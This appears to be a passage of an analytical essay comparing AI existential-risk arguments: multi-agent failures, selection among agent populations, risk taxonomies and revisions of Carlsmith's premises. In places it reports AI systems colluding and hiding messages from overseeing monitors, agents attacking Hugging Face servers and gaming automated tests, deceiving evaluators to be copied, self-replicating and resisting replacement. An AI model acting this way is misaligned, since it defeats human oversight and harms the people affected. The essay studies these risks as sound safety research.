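Finding the person responsible for an AI agent's action may do little to influence the agent. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares an AI agent with a scientist rescuing a failed computer simulation. The scientist knows that cutting corners could harm her career, so the prospect of being held accountable affects what she does. When an AI agent does the same job, any investigation and punishment happen outside the process that chose the action. Accountability then has to work through the people who choose the agent and set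 its permissions.

All these measures work best for finding someone who broke a rule. In the bidding war between the grids, both agents could stay within their permissions, and even a perfect record of their actions would show only what the two governments had authorised. The law has a similar gap. Hammond and colleagues point out that the developer and the user may both escape liability for a harm that neither intended or should have expected. Where several parties are liable, existing law sometimes lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of them.

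### Which problem should come first?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies delegation by the number of humans and AI systems involved. Delegation is *single/single* when one human relies on one system, and *multi/multi* when many humans rely on many systems. One human can also rely on many systems, or many humans on one.

Critch thinks researchers should concentrate on the multi/multi case. Carlsmith disagrees in a footnote, saying he would feel "substantially better" about the situation if researchers solved alignment in the single/single case, though he says he won't argue the point there.

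In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) explains why work on individual AI systems may not be enough. He compares some social processes to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It doesn't matter much who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

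Critch's main example is the "production web", a network of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. In one version, AI replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, banks and regulators try to adapt, but countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones. Every version ends with the companies using up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. Since competition drives all three versions, Critch argues that fixing or shutting down particular systems might not prevent the outcome. He wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the agents.

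A company that sells agents has a commercial reason to make them do what customers want, but much less reason to pay for good outcomes between its customers and everyone else. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect private companies to do too little about multi-agent risks.

The best case for Carlsmith's view begins with the production web itself, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to produce successful business practices. An AI chief executive that really served its shareholders could automate the company just as fully, but it would not help use up the air they breathe. It would warn them early and could help them negotiate with other companies. Aligned systems could also do much of the research on cooperation that Critch wants people to do now.

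A defender of Critch can reply that principals may not give their agents the chance to warn them. A board that finds consultation too slow might tell its AI chief executive to stop asking, while wishing that every other board would require consultation. Competition law might prevent the boards from agreeing to slow down. An honest agent can also forecast poorly, so its warning may come too late or not at all.

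Carlsmith's view seems stronger on extinction, because it is hard to see how agents that serve their principals well would bring about an outcome that kills all of them. Agreements between principals are also worth little if their agents might not keep them, which is a reason to work on single-system alignment first. But if companies would solve most of that problem anyway for commercial reasons, an additional researcher could still do more good by working on cooperation.

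### From costly to existential

Hammond and colleagues deliberately choose smaller-scale examples than Critch's stories, and most of the failures they describe would fall well short of existential catastrophe. For example, collusion over petrol prices makes drivers poorer, but the harm is limited because the stations need customers.

When faithful agents are heading for a disaster their principals would hate, the principals have a strong reason to make a deal. In the changed version of the grid example, each country would give up a lot to avoid the −10 outcome. So for the outcome to be existential, something must prevent the deal or make it come too late, and the agents must control something that people can't restore.

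War is the clearest candidate for such a failure. In a 2024 study, researchers put language models in charge of eight simulated countries. All five models escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. Suppose two real governments overestimated the competence of such agents and gave them authority over nuclear weapons. Each agent might commit in good faith to automatic retaliation as the best way to protect its country, and a false alarm could then start a war before anyone could negotiate. As with an honest mistake by a single agent, governments would first have to hand over that authority, and even a nuclear war might not permanently ruin humanity's future.

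The production web is a slower scenario. People would have years to notice that water or farmland was running out, so it depends on their failing to agree on a response for a very long time. This is easier to believe if each company adds only a little to the damage, as with carbon emissions, than if a few governments can see that their own citizens will die.

Collusion could also contribute indirectly to an existential catastrophe. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to watch another, and they fail if the two cooperate. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. If agents learned to pass such messages for a harmless reason, such as saving time, a misaligned system could later use the same channel to hide an attempt to seize power. If that attempt succeeded, Carlsmith's argument would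 cover the catastrophe, and the collusion would help explain why nobody stopped it.

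## Selection among populations of agents

A population of agents can become more harmful even if no agent in it changes. Suppose 10,000 small companies use AI bookkeeping agents, and a few of the agents keep their notes in a shorthand that other software can't read. Every month some companies switch to a different agent. Companies whose agents use the shorthand switch less often, because moving their records is expensive. New companies copy whatever established companies use. After some years, most companies depend on agents they can't easily replace, although no agent or developer intended this.

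*Selection pressure* occurs when people copy, keep or fund some agents more than others because of how the agents behave. The harm here comes from a change in which agents are in use, whereas the harm in the bidding war between the two power grids came from how two fixed agents dealt with each other.

### Three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, and none of them mentions genes. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread more than others because of their differences. AI agents can meet these conditions in several ways:

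| What spreads | Variation | Retention | Differences in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Developers train different models, and customers retrain them | New models reuse the designs, data and outputs of old ones | Customers choose some models and abandon others |
| Prompts (standing instructions) | Users word them differently | Users copy and edit prompts that worked | Users share some prompts widely and drop others |
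| Memory files (notes kept between tasks) | Each agent records different things | The agent reads its notes before the next task | Owners or agents copy some notes and delete others |
| Deployed agents | One model runs with different prompts, tools and notes | Owners clone agents that work well | Owners keep some agents running and shut others down |

A harmful habit can survive in one of these places after people remove it from another. If a company gives its bookkeeping agent a newer model but lets it read the old notes, the new model may use the same shorthand.

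### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose 1% of agents have a harmful trait, and in each round of copying and replacement their numbers grow 5% more than those of the other agents. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99. After *t* rounds it is:

Ratio = (1/99) × 1.05^*t*

The trait reaches half the population when the ratio is 1, after ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94, rounds. That is nearly eight years if a round lasts a month, or about three months if it lasts a day. Early growth is easy to miss because only about 4% of agents have the trait after 30 rounds.

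This is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, takes it as a starting point:

Change in average trait = covariance of trait and relative fitness + average change between parent and offspring

*Fitness* here means how much a variant reproduces, and relative fitness compares this with the population average. If copies are exact, the second term is zero. If a share *p* of agents have the trait, the first term is 0.05*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + 0.05*p*). The trait's share grows by about 0.05 percentage points in the first round, but by about 1.2 points a round when half the agents have it.

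Now suppose users or regulators shut down some of the agents with the trait in every round:

| Share shut down each round | Change in the ratio each round | What happens to a trait that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5% | Reaches half after about 94 rounds |
| 3% | +1.9% | Reaches half after about 251 rounds |
| 5% | −0.25% | Falls to 0.5% after about 279 rounds |
| 10% | −5.5% | Falls to 0.5% after about 12 rounds |

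Shutting down just under 5% of the agents with the trait each round is enough to stop it from spreading, but this only works on agents that people can recognise. Suppose inspections miss one version of the trait nine times out of ten. A policy that shuts down 10% of agents with the ordinary version would then shut down only 1% of agents with the hidden version, and the hidden version would spread from 1% of the population to half in about 119 rounds.

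### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection would probably favour agents that act against human interests. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. Competition leads companies and governments to use many AI agents and to supervise them less.
2. These agents will vary, resemble earlier agents and spread at different rates, so natural selection will apply to them.
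3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread at the expense of others.
4. The things that make animals cooperate won't protect people. Highly capable agents would gain little from trading favours with humans, and they would have more in common with one another than with us.
5. Competition, and agents' ability to deceive, will weaken the safety measures that could counteract this.
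6. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish, and once they are more capable than humans, humans may lose control of them and of the design of their successors.

An agent can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything, just as a cuckoo can lay its eggs in another bird's nest without intending to exploit that bird. Hendrycks, for example, compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner, and other companies may copy it.

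The argument depends most on its third and fifth steps. Hendrycks accepts that people might keep control of which agents spread, or that altruistic agents might do best, but he considers both unlikely by default. His suggested defences include better training objectives, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, groups of AI systems that restrain dangerous ones, and regulation.

### Breeding and wild evolution

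In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this would make them selfish. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that are typical only of *blind* selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

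For them, the main question is who controls reproduction. Developers decide which models to build and release, so AI systems are domesticated for now. Developers can also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas wild evolution mostly works through small changes that parents pass to their offspring.

Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. But in those cases people want the dangerous trait, so the danger is closer to misuse than to the accidental spread that Hendrycks describes.

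Hendrycks can reply that no single breeder controls a competitive market. Boudry and Friederich counter that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while companies and countries competed. Passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash, and regulators punish those airlines. The comparison is encouraging where harm is as visible as a plane crash, but less so for the bookkeeping agents, because each company sees only its own switching costs and may even think its agent is unusually reliable.

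Breeders can also get traits they didn't choose. Boudry and Friederich mention domesticated crops, such as potatoes, that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. They use this example to show that people have long bred things they didn't understand, and argue that such ignorance doesn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. That seems right about ignorance in general, but whether it holds for AI depends on how breeders judge the results.

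In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors, while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both deception and ability. Suppose one agent does work worth 80 points and evaluators give it 80, while another does work worth 78 but makes it look better and gets 84. The evaluators will copy the second agent, even though they are choosing deliberately and want the best work.

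Boudry and Friederich consider a similar objection, that an agent might hide its selfishness in order to be selected. They reply that this argument is close to circular because it assumes the agent is already selfish. They also see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The circularity reply applies to an agent that plots to survive, but not to the agent that scored 84, which might just have a habit of leaving out bad news.

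Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for flattering evaluators, but agents can also cheat on automated tests, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to do. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't allow them to adapt their designs to how people behave. Without further assumptions, selection in the model doesn't always raise fitness, which can even fall towards zero because a system may design worse successors. If fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself, fitness settles at the highest level the systems can reach.

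Another objection is that copies of one model vary too little for selection to matter. If copying is exact, average fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness, a result known as Fisher's theorem. A million identical agents have no variance, so selection has no effect on them. In practice, agents that share a model can have different prompts, tools and notes, and selection can act on those differences. But selection is then limited to what that one model can do, which is a much smaller range than evolution has in animals.

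### Language models that evolve

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tests whether language models can meet all three conditions without a person choosing each generation. Copying a model's file exactly gives no variation, so Hintze built tiny models that each write a program to train their offspring. Any errors in the program's text become mutations.

In one experiment, 100 such models competed for a fixed amount of computing power. The first model made an exact copy of itself about 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations the rate was 92%, and every surviving model had inherited the same two mutations. Accurate copying spread without anyone selecting for it, because models that copied themselves accurately left more working offspring.

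An earlier run shows how a trait can spread even when it is disastrous for the population. Hintze let models reproduce in proportion to how efficiently they copied themselves. One mutant copied itself very efficiently because it barely trained its offspring, and in generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, so the population died out in generation 18.

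Traits that don't affect reproduction can also decay. One line of models carried 100 facts that had no influence on which models reproduced, and after 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors. A safety habit could decay in the same way if it didn't help anyone's sales, nobody tested for it, and each new model learned mainly from the last one.

These results don't carry over easily to large models. When Hintze mutated models' internal weights directly, most populations at the highest mutation rate died out, and twelve of the surviving populations stopped evolving because a mutation switched off the line of code that produced mutations. Teaching a new model using the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial-style model, took two to three days, and the new model had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that producing 100 better copies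 would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on this path for now, but that someone could already evolve a tiny program to exploit a security flaw. The study didn't test models that copy their weights and then retrain the copy on data they have inherited and changed. This is the most important gap here because such models would combine easy copying with variation, and people already retrain copies of models all the time.

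### Copying, spreading and selling

Agents would have to copy themselves without permission for selection to escape human control. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, splits this ability into parts that researchers can test separately, such as obtaining computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the test, and success rates on self-replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

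AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the improvement occurred only in controlled, simplified environments. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. It had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to replicate. Its RepliBench results date from the third quarter of 2025, so they are limited evidence about newer agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, which is part of what replication requires, but installing a large model on someone else's computers and keeping it running is much harder.

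Agents can also pass on behaviour without copying a model. Some of OpenAI's agents left behind tools and access that agents running on a different model later used, and a simulated attack spread from one agent to another through a doctored image. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less effect when traits pass between lineages like this. But a harmful trait can also spread faster this way, since it can reach new agents without people replacing one agent with another.

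Users tended to give higher ratings to the conversations with Claude that Anthropic found worrying, which is some evidence that the market could reward harmful traits. If developers train on such ratings, or if happier users stay longer, models that flatter people could gain a small advantage like the one in the calculation. Anthropic's study doesn't show that this has happened, and a developer that notices the problem can ignore the ratings.

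These studies give evidence for each condition separately, but none followed a population of deployed agents for many rounds and found that a harmful trait spread because it helped the agents persist. Hintze's populations come closest, but they were tiny models in a sandbox.

### Two ways past the premises

The bookkeeping agents could dominate their market without meeting Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. None of them needs to understand what power is or plan to keep it. If agents like these spread through banks, hospitals and governments, people could become unable to replace them even if premise 1 were false. Premise 4 wouldn't apply either, because none of the agents would be seeking power. The outcome would look much like gradual disempowerment, and selection would help explain why the remaining agents were the hardest to remove.

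Selection could also produce agents that do seek power, which Carlsmith's argument would cover. If evaluators reward agents for looking safe, unsafe agents that look attractive become more common, which supports premise 3. If some of those agents resist replacement on purpose, they help make premise 4 true.

Selection among agents gives the power-seeking argument a second source of support. Thorstad's criticisms concern instrumental convergence, so someone who accepts them could still expect power-seeking agents if selection among them were blind. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), also thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions, and finds it strange that people neglect natural selection, a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

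Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. They call systems that escape human control in this way "feral". Even then, they think, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection. That would do little to reduce the danger if the systems planned it around goals that people don't share.

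While people still control copying, they can reverse the spread of a harmful trait by steadily shutting down a small share of the agents that have it. An existential catastrophe would require people to miss the trait, or be unwilling to act on it, until there was almost nowhere they could still shut the agents down. Self-replication would make that point easier to reach, but Hintze notes that, for now, large models need so much computing power that covert copying would be easy to detect.

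## What newer risk frameworks cover

Carlsmith's six premises form an argument that links claims about AI to a conclusion, so a reader can give one claim a lower probability and see how the overall probability changes. A taxonomy sorts dangers into groups, and it can include a danger that is very unlikely or would never do more than local damage.

Most newer frameworks for AI risk are taxonomies. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and found that most taxonomies describe risks without explaining them. These frameworks list many of the dangers that Carlsmith leaves out, but readers still need a separate argument to judge whether any of those dangers could end in existential catastrophe.

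We can't always add the probabilities of each category to get the total risk, because categories often overlap. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe that involves misuse and a 5% chance of one that involves misaligned AI. If both figures include the same 2% chance that a misaligned system succeeds with a criminal's help, the total is 8%, not 10%.

### How the frameworks divide the risks

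*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added *structural* risks to the then-common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. It distinguished the three by whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Stopping a malicious user prevents misuse, and a more careful engineer can prevent an accident, but changing any one person's behaviour leaves a structural risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

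An apparent accident can have structural causes. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018 after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but it had detected the victim early enough to brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

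Zwetsloot and Dafoe also describe a danger that doesn't require an AI agent to fail or even act. If AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might strike first in a crisis because it feared losing its ability to retaliate.

Negligence is harder to classify. A commenter under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads the post as saying that much, perhaps most, of the existential risk comes from people who are negligent but don't intend harm. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that "accident" can still imply blame, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person was at fault. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) has a separate category for wilful indifference. It sorts risks by accountability: whose actions cause the harm, whether those people act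 as one, and whether they act deliberately.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sort risks by cause in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The cause is intentional for malicious use, structural for AI races, accidental for organisational failures, and internal to the AI system for rogue AI. In a race, companies or armies that fear falling behind may give AI more and more decisions until humans have lost control.

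Slattery and colleagues use two taxonomies of AI risk. One classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The other sorts risks into seven areas of harm, such as privacy and misinformation. They coded the cause of about 21% of the risks as "other" because the source was unclear or the harm came from people and AI interacting. When a person misuses an agent, for example, the harm can be hard to attribute to either one alone.

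*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's risk framework. It groups risks by how a developer could reduce them, which depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent. The four groups are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing in one country. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks what another country's national security adviser should worry about, and gives five answers:

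- The new country might have hostile goals of its own.
- Terrorists or other outsiders might use its people to cause destruction.
- A dictator or company that controlled it might use it to seize power.
- It might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if it traded peacefully.
- The rapid changes it brought might destabilise the world in ways nobody foresaw.

He generally introduces each danger by supposing that people have dealt with the earlier ones, whereas each of Carlsmith's later premises assumes that things have already gone wrong.

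These frameworks would label the attack on Hugging Face differently. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment, since many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, it could count as rogue AI, or as an organisational failure because OpenAI missed several warnings. Slattery and colleagues would probably also record that it happened before deployment, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI was still testing. Someone who used only one of these labels might improve the training but not the monitoring, or the reverse.

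### Harms that accumulate

Atoosa Kasirzadeh sorts existential risks by how the catastrophe happens. A *decisive* risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as an AI takeover. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken political and economic systems until they can no longer withstand a shock.

Jedlička summarises her main example, the "Perfect Storm MISTER" scenario, in which AI assistants manipulate people, digital and biological threats grow, surveillance erodes trust, and AI destabilises the economy and infringes people's rights. These problems slowly converge and set off a chain of events that ends in the irreversible collapse of society.

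Suppose each crisis destroys 10% of a society's remaining ability to cope with crises, and people repair half of that loss before the next one. The society has 95% of its original ability after one crisis, about 60% after 10 and 36% after 20. A later crisis could therefore destroy a society that would easily have survived it at the start. But if people repaired the whole loss each time, the losses would not accumulate. Jedlička's complaint that such accounts leave out resistance and correction is partly about this repair rate.

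Accumulative risk resembles gradual disempowerment, but in Kasirzadeh's scenario governments and companies stop working. Under gradual disempowerment, they may keep working very efficiently while no longer serving people. The smaller harms could cost far more than a trillion dollars without making Carlsmith's fourth premise true, because they don't require any AI system to seek power.

How fast a catastrophe happens is a separate question from what causes it. Mistakes by AI agents could cause a decisive catastrophe, for example if an agent mistakenly launched nuclear missiles, or contribute to an accumulative one through thousands of smaller errors.

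### Coverage of the seven routes

The table compares how five of the frameworks treat misaligned power-seeking and the seven routes outside Carlsmith's argument. "Covered" means the framework names the route or has a category that clearly includes it. "Partly" means the framework includes only some versions of the route, or mentions it without treating it as a separate danger.

| Framework | Power-seeking | Honest mistakes | Reckless agents | Misuse | Human power grabs | Gradual loss of influence | Failures among agents | Selection |
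|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Partly | Covered | Partly | Covered | Partly | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Covered | Partly | Partly | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly | Covered |
| Shah and colleagues | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly | Covered | Covered | Absent |
| Amodei | Covered | Partly | Partly | Covered | Covered | Covered | Absent | Absent |
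| Slattery and colleagues | Covered | Covered | Partly | Covered | Partly | Covered | Covered | Partly |

All five cover misuse, but only *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* clearly covers selection among agents. Slattery and colleagues found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the 74 frameworks they reviewed. That low percentage is not evidence that the risks are small.

Amodei has no category for honest mistakes, but one of his examples is close to one. An AI system might conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players, and so exterminate humanity. A few months after he gave this example, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers after deciding that it was in a simulation, though the harm was tiny by comparison.

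Some of his other examples don't fit any column well. An AI system might decide that humans deserve to die because they eat animals, or develop a violent or paranoid personality. He writes that "none of these are power-seeking, exactly". Some of these cases would add to the total in Carlsmith's estimate, which explicitly leaves out misaligned systems that do fatal harm without seeking power. But a system trying to kill everyone would probably need money, computers and secrecy first, and if it tried to get them, the six premises could cover it after all.

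Amodei also criticises the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He thinks it treats a vague argument about incentives as proof, and wrongly assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal. This is a good reply to people who think catastrophe is certain, but Carlsmith doesn't, and his estimates leave a lot of room for training to work. Amodei gives no probabilities and says nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". But he says people should probably worry substantially more about large actors seizing power than about small groups causing destruction.

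### What Google DeepMind's plan leaves out

Shah and colleagues are concerned with *severe harm*, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. Their technical plan addresses two of their four areas:

| Area | What happens | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI system cause harm against the developer's intent | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | Yes |
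| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm through a short series of outputs, without knowing that it will | No |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented it | No |

DeepMind's plan for misuse starts with testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, the company adds protections, such as stronger security and limits on who can use the model. For misalignment, the company tries to train the model to behave as intended, then adds monitoring and access controls that should limit the harm even if training has failed.

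Shah and colleagues give "knowingly" a very broad meaning. A harmful output counts as misaligned if the reason for it lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it. A joke about death told at a funeral is a mistake if nobody told the system about the funeral. If training rewards a trading system for making money and punishes it for insider trading only when someone catches it, the system may come to "honestly believe" that its fraud is legitimate. Shah and colleagues would still call the fraud misaligned.

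DeepMind's plan may therefore cover some errors that Carlsmith's argument does not. The grid agent misled by a faulty sensor makes a mistake under both definitions. But if a model misreads a rare date format because of a quirk in its training, the error could arguably count as misalignment under DeepMind's definition, even though the model's objective is sound.

They leave mistakes out of the plan mainly because ordinary safety engineering works well when nobody is trying to defeat it. Defences that can stop an attacker should also stop most errors. They still recommend making AI systems more capable, keeping them out of extremely high-stakes situations, checking each action before it takes effect, and introducing systems in stages. They think severe harm is most plausible in military uses and in research, where an AI system might inadvertently invent something dangerous.

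This is a reasonable decision for most mistakes, and the recovery of data in the Baude, PocketOS and Lemkin cases supports it. But Shah and colleagues also expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety. A shared blind spot in that work could weaken the plan's defences against misalignment. Making the systems more capable might not be enough, because people tend to give more authority to agents that make fewer errors.

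Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because each one often needs its own solution, and many require new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. Their examples include gradual loss of control to AI and more stable dictatorships. They expect alignment research to help somewhat, because governments could then require AI systems to follow rules that are hard to specify exactly.

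A coup by a chief executive whose company's models are secretly loyal to him fits none of the four areas well. If his wishes count as the developer's intent, it is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't clearly structural either, since changing one person's behaviour would prevent it. The plan recommends limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own. This limit is meant to prevent theft, though it might also make the coup harder.

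On misalignment, the plan comes closer to an argument than a taxonomy usually does. Shah and colleagues describe three conditions that could together produce an AI system that seeks power and deliberately disempowers humanity:

1. Training rewards a flawed goal, which they consider very common and hard to avoid.
2. The system learns an undesirable long-term goal. Their estimate ranges from "very unlikely" to "plausible", and they had not yet seen an example.
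3. The system can plan well enough to pursue that goal in new situations, which they consider very likely as capabilities improve.

This path requires all three conditions, so it can't be more likely than the second one. Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty about premise 3 concerns a similar question, whether training will produce systems that seek power. But Shah and colleagues describe likelihood in words instead of giving numerical estimates like Carlsmith's, and they don't estimate whether such a system would succeed.

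### Who has to act

Newer frameworks set some of their clearest duties for misuse involving weapons or cyberattacks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks from their most advanced models: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control (which includes misaligned power-seeking), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list omits AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, but signatories must also look for other large-scale risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but it reviews evidence and imposes no duties.

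Amodei's essay, published on 26 January 2026, says more than most about who should act. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered the essay a must-read more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei wants companies to address the risk of AI systems with hostile goals by improving training, examining models' internal workings, monitoring their use and publishing any problems. He also supports laws that require companies to be open about these practices. Anthropic runs filters that block dangerous outputs related to biological weapons, and in some models these make up nearly 5% of the cost of running the model. A competitor could save that money by removing its filters, so he thinks governments may have to require them.

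To prevent power grabs, he wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips to China, limit their own use of AI against citizens, and watch AI companies closely, including his own. The chip restrictions would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. For unemployment and concentrated wealth, he proposes better data, philanthropy and higher taxes on the rich. He gives nobody specific responsibility for the unforeseen effects in his last category, but hopes that trustworthy AI will help people anticipate and prevent them.

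Giving each category of risk to a different team can hide conflicts between the categories, such as the trade-off between improving alignment and preventing misuse. A company that judged its alignment team only by how faithfully its models followed instructions would overlook the risk of misuse. To reduce that risk, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend making systems robust, controlling what they can do and, above all, governing them well. Amodei describes a similar conflict between governments' goals, since overreacting to the threat of AI-assisted terrorism could lead to the kind of surveillance state he fears.

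## Ways to amend or replace the six premises

Someone who thinks Carlsmith's argument leaves out too much could present it as one route to catastrophe among several, loosen its wording, add other arguments beside it, or start instead from the ways humanity might survive. A good version should have premises that support its conclusion and can be checked against evidence. It should also avoid counting any catastrophe twice and help people decide what to do.

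Few people seem to have published attempts to amend or replace the six premises. Thorstad still uses them in his 2026 critique, and nobody seems to have published a rewrite in 2025 or 2026 that covers the other routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats catastrophic risk as specific to each pathway, but it builds its own framework. The most developed alternative is a recent exchange among philosophers about how humanity might survive AI.

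### Label the argument as one route

The smallest change leaves all six premises alone and states the conclusion more carefully:

- By 2070, misaligned power-seeking by AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe. Other routes need their own arguments.

The last three premises are enough to support this conclusion. If deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and this permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and if that is an existential catastrophe, the conclusion holds whether or not the incentives to build the systems were strong. Premises 1 to 3 explain why premise 4 might be true, and they divide the estimate into parts that people can discuss separately.

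Labeling the argument as covering only power-seeking avoids double counting, because there is only one route to count. People can also look for evidence on each premise, such as whether developers catch power-seeking in tests before release. But the argument offers little guidance to people outside AI development, such as an election official who wants to prevent a coup.

### Loosen premises 3 and 4

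Premises 3 and 4 cover power-seeking only if it happens "because of problems with their objectives". Without that phrase, they would say:

- 3\. Building APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways once deployed will be much harder than building ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
- 4\. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.

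Under the looser wording, investigators would no longer have to work out what an agent's objective was. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers after deciding that it was in a simulation. Its false belief may have been an honest mistake or a product of its training, but the case would count either way. Some misuse would count too, because "unintended" refers to the designers' wishes, and Anthropic didn't intend Claude to break into companies for the GTG-1002 hackers.

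This change weakens the case for premise 5. Carlsmith expects an agent with a faulty objective to resist correction, but an agent that took power by mistake may give it back when someone points out the mistake. Covering more cases can't lower the total probability, but the added cases may be much less likely to end in permanent disempowerment.

Removing "unintended" as well would give:

- 3\. Building APS systems that never seek power once deployed will be much harder than building ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
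- 4\. Some deployed APS systems will seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.

AI-enabled coups now count, since it no longer matters that the ruler wanted the robots to take power. (If only "unintended" were removed, it would be unclear whether a coup counts, because a loyal robot army has exactly the objectives its ruler chose, and people would disagree about whether those objectives are a problem.) But premise 3 becomes almost trivial. Any company that uses an agent to win customers or raise money wants it to gain a kind of power, so agents that never gain any would be hard to build and sell. Someone could therefore be nearly certain of this premise without learning anything about the danger.

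Carlsmith's own fallback, to look only at catastrophic behaviour, would also change premise 5, which otherwise refers back to power-seeking:

- 3\. Building APS systems that never behave catastrophically once deployed will be much harder than building ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
- 4\. Some deployed APS systems will behave catastrophically and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
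- 5\. Some of this behaviour will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans.

Carlsmith finds "catastrophic" too broad. He also finds it too narrow, because an AI system can gain power without doing anything catastrophic, especially before its release or when many systems share influence. He rejects "unwanted" as well, because people may also find a system's lack of a skill unwanted. For example, he might want AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, to help him find love.

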